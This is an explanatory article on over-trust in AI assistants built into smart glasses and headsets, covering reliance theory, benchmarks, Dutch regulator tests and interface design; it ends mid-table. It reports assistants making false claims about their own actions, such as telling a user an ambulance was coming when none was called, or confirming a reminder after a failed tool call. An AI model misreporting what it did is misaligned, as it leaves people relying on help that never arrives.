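# Over-trust in AI assistants in headsets and smart glasses

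## What is a headset AI assistant, and what counts as over-trusting it?

A headset AI assistant uses the cameras and microphones in a headset or smart glasses to answer the wearer's questions or give advice. For example, someone looking at a menu in a foreign language can ask what a dish is and hear the reply without taking out a phone. The software is typically a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Over-trust means expecting more of the assistant than it can deliver. Researchers studied over-trust in autopilots, ship navigation and factory control long before such glasses were sold, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

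Some of these devices are extended reality (XR) displays, which either add virtual content to the user's view of the real world, as in augmented reality (AR), or replace that view, as in virtual reality (VR). Companies use the term more loosely than researchers do. Google, for example, calls its software for glasses and headsets Android XR, even on glasses without a display.

### The devices and their assistants in late 2026

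The simplest devices are camera glasses that look like ordinary spectacles and answer only by voice. They contain a camera, microphones and small speakers. Meta sells them under the Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta names. It launched the own-brand Meta Glasses in June, from $299 (Meta, 2026). Its assistant, Meta AI, runs on a model called Muse Spark on those glasses, and on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the US and Canada. A third generation of the Ray-Ban model followed in September, from $449 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*).

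Google and Samsung are about to join this market with frames from Gentle Monster and Warby Parker. Google's notice of 12 November, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026), lists a 12-megapixel camera and hands-free help from Gemini, Google's assistant. According to Mehta (2026), in *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*, sales start on 10 December in the US and South Korea, from $395, and until then customers can only pre-order. The glasses have no screen (9to5Google, *These are the first Android XR audio glasses*, 2026), and all output comes from the speakers.

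Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which Meta announced in September at $349, looks similar but falls outside the definition. The wearer can talk with an AI assistant, but Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) describes Meta's new line as glasses without cameras. An assistant with no camera can still give a wrong answer about the weather or a restaurant's opening hours, but it can't misinterpret the street in front of the wearer because it can't see it.

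Glasses with a small display add text and pictures to the assistant's voice. Meta Ray-Ban Display went on sale in the US in September 2025. Meta said at the launch that the $799 price included a wristband that turns muscle signals into commands. It describes the display as a "discreet heads-up overlay in your right lens" that shows notifications, directions or AI responses. Google also plans display glasses, but its audio glasses will come first, according to *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, May 2026).

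Full headsets cover the eyes and can fill most of the view. Samsung's Galaxy XR is a mixed-reality headset, which can combine virtual objects with the wearer's real surroundings. Bloomberg's *Google Says First AI Glasses With Gemini Will Arrive in 2026* (2025) treats it as an existing product, separate from the coming glasses. It runs Android XR, and Google's *A new look at how Android XR will bring Gemini to glasses* presents Gemini as the assistant for headsets on that platform too. Headsets and glasses are becoming harder to tell apart. Wareable described Project Aura, a pair of glasses connected by cable to a phone-sized processor, as running the same full applications as the Galaxy XR. Meta's VR Glasses, due in spring 2027 at $1,300, weigh about 100 grams and also need a wired unit. Huamani and Ortutay report that wearers will be able to give Meta's AI agent voice commands.

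An agent here is an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In Izadi's example, Gemini prepares a coffee order while the phone stays in the wearer's pocket, and the wearer only has to give the final confirmation. Meta also has an agent, called Muse (not the Muse Spark model), and in September the company was still working to bring it to its glasses.

The makers advertise all this as understanding. Meta promises an assistant that "understands the world from your perspective", and Samsung (2026) calls its glasses "Built to understand the world alongside users in real time". A buyer who has never used the product has little else to judge it by.

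### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation in workplaces and vehicles. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is therefore involved when a wearer asks whether a mushroom is edible, since a wrong answer could poison them, but hardly at all when they ask for the name of a cloud.

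Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system and the person's confidence in doing the job alone all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

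People can rely on an assistant even when they don't trust it. For example, a driver who wears camera glasses might rate her trust in the assistant at two out of seven because it has given her wrong answers before. One morning she is late, a van is waiting behind her, and the parking sign has three panels with different hours and an arrow on each. She asks whether she can park there until noon. The assistant says yes, so she parks, and she comes back to a fine. She followed the advice despite her low trust because she didn't think she had a minute to read the sign herself. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. When an assistant answers in a second or two, being in a hurry makes people more likely to use it.

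Or perhaps she distrusts the assistant in general but thinks it good enough for signs, and the questionnaire measured only her general trust. Either way, a low score would not have predicted what she did. Researchers measure trust mainly with questionnaires and reliance by watching behaviour, so lower trust ratings don't show that a design stops people from following wrong answers.

Lee and See cite an older laboratory study of automation, not headsets, that gives reason for caution about questionnaires. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) grouped people by their scores on a scale of general complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the comparison group, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at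 adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Because the scale measures a general disposition rather than trust in a particular device, the result doesn't make trust ratings worthless, but it does rule out using them to predict who will miss an error.

Lee and See name three bases of trust: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works, and whether the method suits the task) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). People putting on smart glasses for the first time haven't seen how they perform, and almost no one understands how a vision-language model works. Their trust therefore rests on purpose, which they learn about through advertising, and on reputation, which Lee and See also count as an influence on early trust. Later experience can also mislead, because a long run of good answers may lead to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less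 than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the wearer accepts or rejects it. In the table's example, the assistant tells a driver whether she may park.

| | The wearer accepts the advice | The wearer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: she parks legally. | Under-reliance, a failure: she drives on and pays for a garage. |
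| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, a failure: she parks and gets a fine. | Appropriate rejection: she reads the sign and drives on. |

Over-reliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice in favour of something worse. A driver who ignores a correct answer but reaches the same conclusion by reading the sign is not under-relying on the system, since the driver has lost only a minute.

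These terms are close to misuse and disuse, an older pair that Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The people in these examples either left a machine running or refused to run it. A headset assistant gives advice one answer at a time, so it is more natural to count single acceptances and rejections, but reliance still comes in degrees. A pedestrian who hears that the road is clear may step out at once or look both ways while stepping out.

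The term "over-reliance" describes what happened without blaming the wearer, who may have had no way to know that the answer was wrong.

A count of over-reliance also does not show by itself that the assistant did harm. Suppose a wearer asks 100 questions, the assistant answers 90 of them correctly, and the wearer alone would have got 70 right. If she accepts every answer, she over-relies ten times, never under-relies and ends with 90 right answers. If she ignores the assistant, she never over-relies, but she ends with 70 right answers and under-relies between 20 and 30 times, depending on how many of her own 30 mistakes are on questions the assistant also gets wrong. The ideal wearer accepts the 90 good answers, rejects the ten bad ones and works those out herself, for a total between 90 and 100. An intervention that only makes people suspicious moves them from accepting everything towards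 ignoring the assistant, and a study that reports only over-reliance would record this as a success.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. Ten wrong restaurant tips are a reasonable trade for 20 extra right answers, but the trade looks much worse if one of the ten mistakes is about an oncoming car.

### Why one level of trust does not fit

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See divide the idea into calibration, resolution, and specificity. They use calibration more narrowly to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a system that is nearly always right about as much as one that is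 right half the time. Specificity describes whether a person trusts each function separately or the system as a whole (functional), and whether trust follows changes from moment to moment or only the long-run average (temporal).

A wearer of smart glasses needs to judge how far to trust each of the assistant's functions separately. Suppose an assistant reads 95% of street signs correctly, but only 60% of its distance judgments are good enough to act on. A wearer who uses both functions equally often, and has learned the average, will expect a good answer about 78% of the time. Her overall opinion of the assistant is accurate, but she trusts its sign reading too little and over-trusts it by a wide margin when she relies on it to judge distances at a kerb. For the same reason, a wearer cannot use a single accuracy figure for the whole assistant to decide how far to believe a particular answer.

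The functions also draw on different information. Izadi explains that Google's glasses use the wearer's position and the direction the wearer is facing to give directions. Decoding a parking sign requires an image, and restaurant reviews must come from a source other than the camera. Each source can fail while the others work, and on audio glasses all the answers arrive through the same speakers. Conditions matter too, since an assistant that reads a sign correctly at noon from the pavement may fail to read it at dusk, through rain, or from a moving bicycle. Lee and See note that people may need specific information about each function to trust each one separately, which an opinion of the product as a whole does not supply.

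### What is particular to headsets

Much of this also applies to a chatbot on a phone. Headsets and glasses differ in where the camera is, what the wearer is doing, and, on some devices, where the answer appears.

The camera sits next to the wearer's eyes, so the assistant works from roughly the wearer's own viewpoint. The wearer can ask about "this" or "that one" without describing the object or stopping to photograph it. A phone user can check a picture on the screen before asking about it, but someone wearing glasses without a display can't check whether the object was in frame or in focus. A forward-facing camera also shares the limits of the wearer's view, so it won't capture a cyclist coming up from behind.

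People use these devices on the move. Meta announced turn-by-turn walking directions for its displayless glasses in June, and the September updates to Meta Ray-Ban Display included better cycling and transit navigation. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, an answer that takes two seconds describes the scene from nearly three metres back. Checking an answer is also harder while walking, because the wearer has to stop or look away from the path. The assistant may also run for long periods. Meta (2025) said wearers could use its live AI mode for an hour or two at a time, and that it wanted to replace the wake word with an assistant that is always available.

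Some devices can also show world-anchored cues, which are labels, arrows or highlights that stay fixed to a place or object in the real scene as the wearer's head moves. These cues require a display and tracking of the surroundings, which Wareable describes for Project Aura, a device with three cameras for following the room and the wearer's hands. Audio glasses cannot draw them, and a line of text in one lens does not count as one. Unlike a spoken answer, a world-anchored cue depends on registration, meaning how exactly the virtual content lines up with the real object. An assistant may identify the correct valve on a boiler while the arrow lands on the valve next to it. A wearer who turns the valve under the arrow is relying on both the identification and the arrow's placement, and she cannot tell a fault in one from a fault in the other.

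## What do these assistants get wrong about the scene in front of them?

A headset assistant may answer wrongly because its model misread the picture, the microphone missed a word, the camera took its picture too late, or a web search returned the opening hours of the wrong shop. The design of the interface can make these faults harder to notice.

### From a spoken question to an answer

Suppose a man walking past a row of shops looks at a pharmacy and asks his glasses, "When does that close? Remind me to come back before then." The steps differ between products, and simpler assistants skip some, but a full assistant does roughly the following.

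The microphones record the question and software turns it into text. If a passing bus drowns out the second sentence, he will hear a closing time but get no reminder. The software may also transcribe the words of someone standing next to him.

Next the assistant needs a picture, either a single photo or a few frames from a running video. The wearer may have turned towards the kerb by the time he finishes speaking, so the picture shows the road and not the pharmacy he asked about. Video also has gaps. *EgoPass-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well AI models judge video filmed from a walker's viewpoint, gave one group of models about two frames per second. At that rate, a cyclist riding at five metres a second travels two and a half metres between frames. The glasses often send the picture elsewhere at this point, which adds a delay. Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers'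 association, found in *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (2026) that when a wearer asks the AI in Meta's glasses a question, the glasses send photos to Meta without blurring bystanders' faces.

The assistant may also use his position, but satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, enough to put him in front of the bakery next door. The assistant can also misjudge distance, because an ordinary photo does not record how far away things are. The model has to infer depth from clues such as size and overlap, and a small van nearby can look much like a large one further off.

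The vision-language model then receives the text, the picture and perhaps the location, and has to work out what "that" refers to. If two shop signs are in view, it may choose the wrong one. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026), which describes an experimental assistant run on RayNeo X2 glasses, sorts the assistant's failures into four groups: perception errors, such as misplacing an object in a cluttered scene, misunderstandings of what the user meant, including words like "that", faulty requests to other software, and memory failures. Perception errors and misunderstandings were the most common, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly.

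Memory can fail in two ways. If the man asked about the same pharmacy in July, the assistant may repeat hours that have since changed. It may also have lost something it needs, as *Egocentric Co-Pilot* did when it left a relevant event out of its compressed record. Even the previous few seconds can matter. Wang and colleagues showed models some clips both alone and with the clip just before, and they needed separate reference answers because the earlier footage sometimes changed the right answer.

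To find the closing time and set the reminder, the model makes tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a search engine or a calendar. The search may return the hours of a different branch, and the calendar may create nothing if the request lacks a time. The model can still write "I've set a reminder" after a failed call unless the developers build in a check that the call succeeded.

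Errors can also arise when the assistant delivers its answer as speech or as an overlay. A correct "it's on your left" becomes wrong if the wearer turns around before hearing it, and on a device that anchors visual cues to real-world locations, an arrow can land on the wrong building.

Small failure rates add up along this route. If an answer depended on six stages that each worked 97% of the time, and the failures were independent, about 83% of answers would have no faults. This is only an illustration, because real failures aren't independent (darkness spoils both the picture and the tracking). But it shows why a good score for the model alone is weak evidence that the whole product is reliable.

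People's ratings of an assistant may not reveal these faults either. In the developers' own comparison, *Egocentric Co-Pilot* averaged 4.68 out of 5, close to the 4.90 for a human's responses, despite all the kinds of error listed above.

### The Dutch regulator's tests

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its tests of AI camera glasses on 19 November 2026 in *AI-camerabrillen onder de loep* ("AI camera glasses under the magnifying glass"). According to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), the authority examined six pairs on sale in the Netherlands and tested two of them at length, using their actual AI, in simulated situations where someone's safety was at stake.

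When a tester asked for advice on resuscitating someone, one pair of smart glasses replied several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called one. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) points out that a wearer who believed this might see no need to call 112, the emergency number.

A better camera would not have prevented this, because the assistant was wrong about what it or someone else had done, not about what was in view. The fault probably lies at the tool-call stage. The glasses may have had no way to call for help, or the assistant may have had one and never used it; Leudal.nieuws.nl gives no cause. The repetition is also less informative than it sounds, because a model usually receives its own earlier replies with each new question, so one false statement about an ambulance can lead to several more in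 the same conversation.

The glasses also made errors when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting warnings of extreme weather, and in another test they did not take into account the safety warnings on toys for young children. One pair gave dating advice to an adult who had expressed interest in a minor, but that was a failure to refuse rather than a misreading of the scene. An error with a leaflet could come from a blurred photo of small print, or from a model that read every word correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. A tester who hears only the answer can't easily tell whether the fix is a better picture or a better model.

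These tests show that products on sale can give dangerous advice, but not how often they do. Leudal.nieuws.nl and Hart van Nederland describe failures without saying how many questions the testers asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from their reports. The authority also chose situations in which a mistake would be serious, so even a known error rate would not apply to questions about menus or monuments. The authority did not measure over-reliance among wearers.

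Buyers cannot use the results to choose between products. Hart van Nederland reports that the authority withheld the brands because it had tested only a sample. A company blog, KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* (2026), cites The Register as reporting that the glasses cost from under €100 to over €500 and that a spokesperson declined to link any result to a price. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the more expensive glasses gave better answers.

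The results may also go out of date quickly. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that the tests took place in September and October and that all the AI features ran on external servers. A maker can therefore change the model without changing the glasses. The article also reports that users don't learn which AI models handle their data, so they can't look up how well those models perform.

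The authority advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use at present. It asked makers to ensure that the AI is reliable enough wherever its advice could affect health or safety. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that trust in the glasses it had examined was not currently justified.

The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom thinks the Dutch privacy authority should have gone much further than urging people not to buy AI smart glasses. Its *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) argues that consumer organisations can review products, while the authority's job is to enforce privacy law, and that the glasses should come off the market. The authority can fine companies for processing personal data unlawfully, but a complete ban is a matter for product-safety bodies, according to InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не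 купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Privacy enforcement would do little about wrong answers unless it removed the product altogether, since glasses that handle data lawfully can still misread a leaflet.

The authority said that AI camera glasses can be valuable for people with low vision or low literacy, and for others who need help understanding their surroundings. It added that reliability matters especially for these users, some of whom cannot check an answer by looking.

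### How often models misjudge a first-person scene

Benchmarks provide the error rates that the Dutch tests lack. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to score different models. For EgoPass-Bench, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues recorded walks through junctions, shopping streets, residential areas and parks with second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They selected 284 clips and prepared 2,201 questions about them. The footage comes from a product that people wear, but the models answered from recordings, and no one's safety depended on the answers.

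Four of the five tasks are multiple-choice questions about whether the wearer moved, which way the wearer's head or path turned, whether a named object moved, and whether a named object affects the wearer's passage. In the fifth, the model must list every object that affects the wearer's passage, without any hint. An object counts if it might collide with the wearer or leave too little room within two seconds, or if the wearer must begin to adjust within that time to avoid trouble later. A parked van can therefore count, and a bicycle moving along a separate path may not.

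The table gives the percentage of questions that people, GPT-6 Astra (the strongest model tested) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly. In the last column, GPT-5.6 Sol received the questions without pictures.

| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the wearer move? | 90 | 86 | 61 | 50 |
| Which way did the head or path turn? | 83 | 44 | 34 | 8 |
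| Did this object move? | 94 | 91 | 87 | 78 |
| Does this object affect the wearer's passage? | 80 | 49 | 47 | 37 |
| *All multiple-choice questions* | 86 | 66 | 57 | 46 |
| List every object that matters | 79 | 56 | 45 | not tested |

GPT-6 Astra is almost as good as people at recognising movement but much worse at working out what the movement means for the wearer. Misjudged movement might explain some of these mistakes, so Wang and colleagues checked 313 comparisons in which Astra had correctly judged both the wearer's movement and the object's. In 96 of them (31%), it still misjudged how the object affected the wearer's ability to pass. An assistant could therefore describe a scene accurately ("a cyclist is coming towards you") but be wrong about whether to step aside.

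The column without pictures shows that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model sees well. GPT-5.6 Sol got 78% of the questions about moving objects right without pictures, and adding them raised its score by only eight or nine points. Presumably it could guess many of the answers from the wording, as a person might guess that a building is standing still. A wearer who tests an assistant with questions like these would hear mostly correct answers but learn little about how well it sees.

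Progress between the two GPT models was also uneven. Scores rose by 25 points for identifying the wearer's own movement and 11 for listing relevant objects, but by less than three for judging how a named object affects passage. Gemma 4 31B had the best result on turning, at 55%, despite being far behind Astra overall. A model chosen for smart glasses by its overall score may therefore be weaker than others at the task it is needed for.

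Besides missing hazards, the models frequently listed objects that posed no collision risk and did not restrict the wearer's movement. An assistant that warned about these objects would interrupt the wearer needlessly, and the wearer might start to ignore even its correct warnings.

The human scores are not perfect either. They are the average of two people who had practised on separate clips, and the two gave the same answer to 82% of the questions about passage. Some of the questions evidently require judgement, but that can't account for the 30-point gap between people and the best model.

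The scores are harder to apply to someone wearing the glasses. Wang and colleagues did not test Muse Spark, the model in Meta's glasses. They also discarded recordings in which important objects were hard to see, so results could be worse at dusk or in heavy rain. On the other hand, the models had only pictures. Glasses with a motion sensor could measure a turn of the head directly, so the low scores for turning may exaggerate the difficulty for such a device. The benchmark also scores whether an answer is right, not whether it comes in time. If an assistant takes two seconds to reply, a correct warning about a conflict two seconds away comes too late to help.

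Older research found a similar divide between naming things and understanding what happens to them. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test in which a model had to choose the right caption for a clip from several that differed by one noun or verb. LaViLa, a model trained on first-person video, got 74% of the nouns right but only 47% of the verbs. LaViLa is much older than the models in the table, so its scores don't show what an assistant can do in late 2026. But the weakness remains. *GazeAgent* (2026), a paper on eye tracking in AI glasses, still lists fine-grained timing and precise location among the difficulties that first-person benchmarks reveal.

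### Questions that contain a mistake

The wearer's question can also be based on a mistake. The man who asks when "that pharmacy" closes might be looking at an optician's with a similar green sign. The assistant should tell him that it isn't a pharmacy. If it instead accepted his description and read out the hours of a nearby pharmacy, he would have no reason to suspect an error, because the answer would fit what he already believed.

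*EgoArgus* (2026) is a benchmark for conflicts between what a user says and what the camera shows. It combines first-person video with user statements that may help the assistant, distract it or contradict the video. Its developers built it partly because earlier research had found that models can fail to reconcile conflicting evidence from words and images. People wearing smart glasses are often walking and describing from memory an object they glanced at for a second, so mistaken descriptions are likely to be common.

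EgoPass-Bench offers some indirect evidence. For 37% of the questions that asked for a list of relevant objects, the correct answer was an empty list because nothing in the clip affected the wearer's passage. The instructions explicitly allowed an empty list, but the models still often named objects that did not matter. A wearer who asks "What do I need to watch out for here?" implies that there is something to find and doesn't tell the assistant that it can answer "nothing." False alarms may well be more frequent in that case, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much more.

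## Which interface patterns make an assistant seem to understand more than it does?

A wearer who hears a wrong answer usually can't see the photo, transcript or search result behind it, so she has to judge the assistant by how it talks, what it refers to and where it puts labels. Eight of these recurring design choices, called interface patterns, can make an assistant seem to have seen, remembered or done more than it has. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments, especially on assistants with a visible body, but the concern about the others is based on reasoning.

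### Meta's cooking demonstration

Several of these patterns appeared together during Meta's Connect keynote on 17 September 2025. Jack Mancuso, an online chef, wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in a kitchen on Meta's campus and started Live AI, a mode in which the assistant receives video and the wearer can talk to it without repeating "Hey Meta". According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), the assistant complimented his setup "with soy sauce and other ingredients". When he asked what to do first to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce, it answered, "You've already combined the base ingredients."

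Mancuso had not yet combined the ingredients. Information Age (2025) gives the same wording and reports that he asked again, to awkward laughter. The assistant repeated its answer and told him to grate some pear into the sauce. Fortune (2025) also reports that the assistant said the ingredients were already combined. Mancuso and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. The venue's speakers had broadcast Mancuso's command, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had sent all of that traffic to a single development server to keep the demonstration separate, and the server was overloaded. "We DDoS'd ourselves, basically," he said, comparing the failure to an attack that floods a server with requests. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the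 cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* reports that the rehearsal had gone well because fewer people were wearing the glasses.

An overloaded server can explain a late answer or a missed question, but not why the assistant described a step that had never happened. UploadVR points out that Bosworth left this unexplained. It suggests that the failing server may have replayed answers stored from a rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration. The model may also have received too few pictures and filled the gap with what usually comes next in a recipe. Nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right.

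Bosworth called the incident a failure of the demonstration, not the product. That is fair for the overload, because hundreds of glasses are unlikely to respond to the same voice in a home kitchen. But video can also drop out on a weak home connection, and the assistant would then need to tell the wearer that it can no longer see the counter. Mancuso instead heard a confident statement about his cooking. The assistant's earlier, correct remark about the soy sauce made this worse by suggesting that it could see what he was doing.

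The assistant gave a false impression of what it had seen, but Mancuso didn't believe it because he could look into the bowl. Someone who had taken over the cooking from a partner halfway through might have believed it and started on the pear.

### Labels that stick to objects

When a headset fixes a label to an object, the wearer may assume that the system has identified the object correctly. In shops and museums, labels usually come from people who know the objects, and the wearer may expect the same of a headset. But a headset can track an object accurately and still misidentify it, for example by holding the label "edible" steady above a poisonous mushroom. A floating label also doesn't show its age or source, so a job title from a profile last updated in 2019 looks the same as one from yesterday.

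Rixen, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *May I Still Define Myself?*, tested what happens when a label contradicts the person it describes. They asked 30 people in the US to imagine attending a conference wearing AR glasses that recognise faces. Participants watched 20-second videos in which a stranger introduced himself while a label showed his name, age, profession and interests. In one video, the label matched what the man said. In another, it read "Unemployed" although he said he was a bartender or a salesman.

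Afterwards the participants reported what they had learned about him. When the label matched what he had said, all 30 gave the right job. When he was labelled unemployed but had just told them his job, 14 repeated the label, eight repeated what he had said and eight gave both.

This is weaker evidence of belief than it first appears. Rixen and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed the contradiction, and a written word that stays in view is easier to remember than a spoken one. The participants had also watched a training video with a correct label, which may have taught them to trust the next one. The sample was small, so the result could also be due to chance. If the 22 people who gave a single answer had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur more than a quarter of the time.

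The study used online videos, not a headset, and did not test the same text on a phone or side panel. So it shows that some people will repeat a label about someone even when it contradicts that person's own account, but not that attaching the label to the person causes this. Experiments on cues in headsets come closer to testing the effect of attachment.

On a seven-point scale, the participants rated their willingness to use the technology at 4.65 on average, but at 3.94 if it might occasionally show false information.

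### Fluent speech with no sign of doubt

People often hear uncertainty in one another's voices. When a colleague pauses, says "I think" and trails off, the listener knows to check the answer. When an assistant answers at once in a steady voice, the wearer may conclude that it knows, although the system has only generated a likely reply and converted it to speech. In *Part 5*, a chapter of a guide for developers, Google promises "natural voice conversations with sub-second latency", and that target is the same for easy and hard questions. A pause may also wrongly suggest doubt, since it is as likely to come from a slow network as from a difficult picture.

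Fluent answers can hide where the information came from. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports that when eight blind or visually impaired people used ChatGPT's live video mode for everyday tasks, its answers often relied on general knowledge instead of the user's surroundings. Suppose a user asks how to start a washing machine. "Turn the dial to cotton and press start" is good advice for many machines, and it sounds the same whether the model has read the dial or guessed that there is one.

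That explains how a wearer could be misled, but it doesn't test the effect of fluency. A test would give the same wrong answer in a hesitant voice and a confident one, then count how many people followed it in each case.

### "Live" video made of separate pictures

Meta (2024) introduced Live AI by promising that the assistant "can see what you see continuously". Journalists repeated this idea. TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* describes an "always-on" assistant that helps by following the wearer's actions, and UploadVR describes a continuous stream. A wearer who thinks the assistant is always watching will expect it to know, for example, whether she has already added salt while cooking.

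Google's Live API, a service that lets developers connect their apps to Gemini, takes one still image per second, according to Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams*. It can therefore miss a brief action, such as someone dropping a pinch of salt into a pot. Google tells developers that this rate is too slow for recognising rapid actions or following fast movement.

The pictures in the live feed are also small. Google Cloud recommends 768 by 768 pixels, or about 0.6 megapixels, roughly a twentieth of what a 12-megapixel camera can capture. The small print on a packet may therefore be legible to the wearer and in a full photo, but not in the live feed.

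These settings are for outside developers, so Google's own glasses may work differently. Meta's announcement gives no frame rate for Live AI. One picture a second is enough for many uses, because a shelf of wine bottles or a bus timetable will look the same a second later. The word "live" misleads mainly when the answer depends on something brief, like whether a light flashed or a child let go of a hand.

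The press descriptions show how informed people understood the feature. It's plausible that buyers understand it the same way, but the descriptions don't measure what wearers believe.

### "That one" and "as you told me"

An assistant that repeats a wearer's vague words, such as "that one", can seem to know which object she means when it is only guessing. Two people in a supermarket can use those words because each can see where the other is looking and notice if the other picks up the wrong jar. A wearer who asks her glasses "Is that one free of nuts?" and hears "Yes, that one's fine" may feel that she and the assistant are looking at the same jar. But the system has only a picture of the shelf and a guess about which jar she meant. A front-facing camera shows where her head is pointing, but only an eye tracker can show which of six jars she is looking at. The reply would sound equally natural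 about any of them. "The jar with the green lid is nut-free" takes a second longer to say but gives her a chance to notice if the assistant has the wrong jar.

An assistant can also seem to understand more than it does when it refers to the past, because recalling one detail correctly doesn't show that it has kept or considered any others. Suppose a man tells his glasses on Monday that his daughter is allergic to sesame. On Thursday he asks for a restaurant and hears, "You liked the Lebanese place last week." He may conclude that the assistant remembers their conversations and has taken the allergy into account, but it may have retrieved one stored note about a restaurant and never searched for anything about his daughter.

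*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research systems, places both problems under "reference grounding", which means connecting a person's words to the right object or past event. The survey links pointing words with the need for confirmation, and memory with the need for repair, so these are known difficulties for designers. The claim that such phrases lead wearers to overestimate the assistant is plausible, but it is an inference.

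Users can lose trust in an assistant when it obviously misunderstands the situation they share. In the ChatGPT test, the assistant undermined blind participants' trust by sometimes asking them to check things by eye and not fully adapting even after they explained that they couldn't see. The supermarket case is more dangerous because nothing in the reply shows that the assistant has misunderstood.

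### Suggestions nobody asked for

An assistant that speaks up at the right moment appears to have been paying attention and to know what the wearer is trying to do. Meta said in its 2024 announcement that Live AI would eventually make useful suggestions "even before you ask". Such a suggestion needs only a trigger, such as a recognised object or a finished step in a recipe. The system may have no record of the wearer's plan or of what she did a moment ago.

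*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), another survey, reports that guidance from Satori, an experimental assistant that offers this kind of help, can stop matching what people are doing when they act outside the camera's view. For example, a cook who adds garlic while looking at a cookbook might then hear a reminder to add it. The assistant in Meta's demonstration made the opposite error, treating a step as done when the cook hadn't done it.

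An assistant's silence can also mislead. If an assistant has warned a wearer about a hot pan and a loose rug, she may take its silence at the top of the stairs to mean that the way is clear, when the camera could just as easily have been pointing at the wall. This is also an inference, and it applies only to assistants that volunteer warnings, because wearers have little reason to expect warnings from a device that never gives them.

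One headset experiment shows how impressive well-timed suggestions can be. In *Reducing Task Load with an Embodied Intelligent Virtual Assistant for Improved Performance* (2020), Kim, de Melo and colleagues asked 34 people wearing a HoloLens, Microsoft's AR headset, to rank 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each participant did this once alone, once with a voice assistant, and once with the same assistant shown as a miniature woman walking on the table. Both versions of the assistant offered up to ten suggestions without being asked.

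The assistant's advice was good because the software compared the participant's ranking with a survival expert's and picked the change that would improve the score most. For each item, the researchers had written one argument for moving it up and another for moving it down. If the participant ranked the flashlight too low, the assistant praised it as a quick and reliable signal at night. If they ranked it too high, the assistant warned that the battery would soon run out. One participant said it felt like "communicating with another more knowledgeable person". That impression was understandable, since the advice did come from an expert's ranking. But the assistant had only looked up which way to move the flashlight and played the matching argument, without weighing up its usefulness.

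### A body that looks, points and walks

AR headsets can show a virtual assistant with a body, which most glasses on sale cannot. People judge what others are paying attention to by where they look and walk. When a virtual woman turns towards a lamp, the user may infer that she can see it, although the software needs only the lamp's position to animate the turn.

Kim, Boelling and colleagues (2018), in *Does a Digital Assistant Need a Body?*, compared three versions of a "lab assistant". Fifteen people tried each version while wearing a Meta 2, an AR headset from a company unrelated to today's Meta. The first version was only a voice. The second was a life-size virtual woman who stayed in one place, gestured and pretended to use a tablet. The third walked around the room and out of the door to carry out her tasks. A hidden operator simulated the AI by watching on video and triggering recorded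 phrases and movements. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the participants rated | Voice only | Body standing still | Body that walks |
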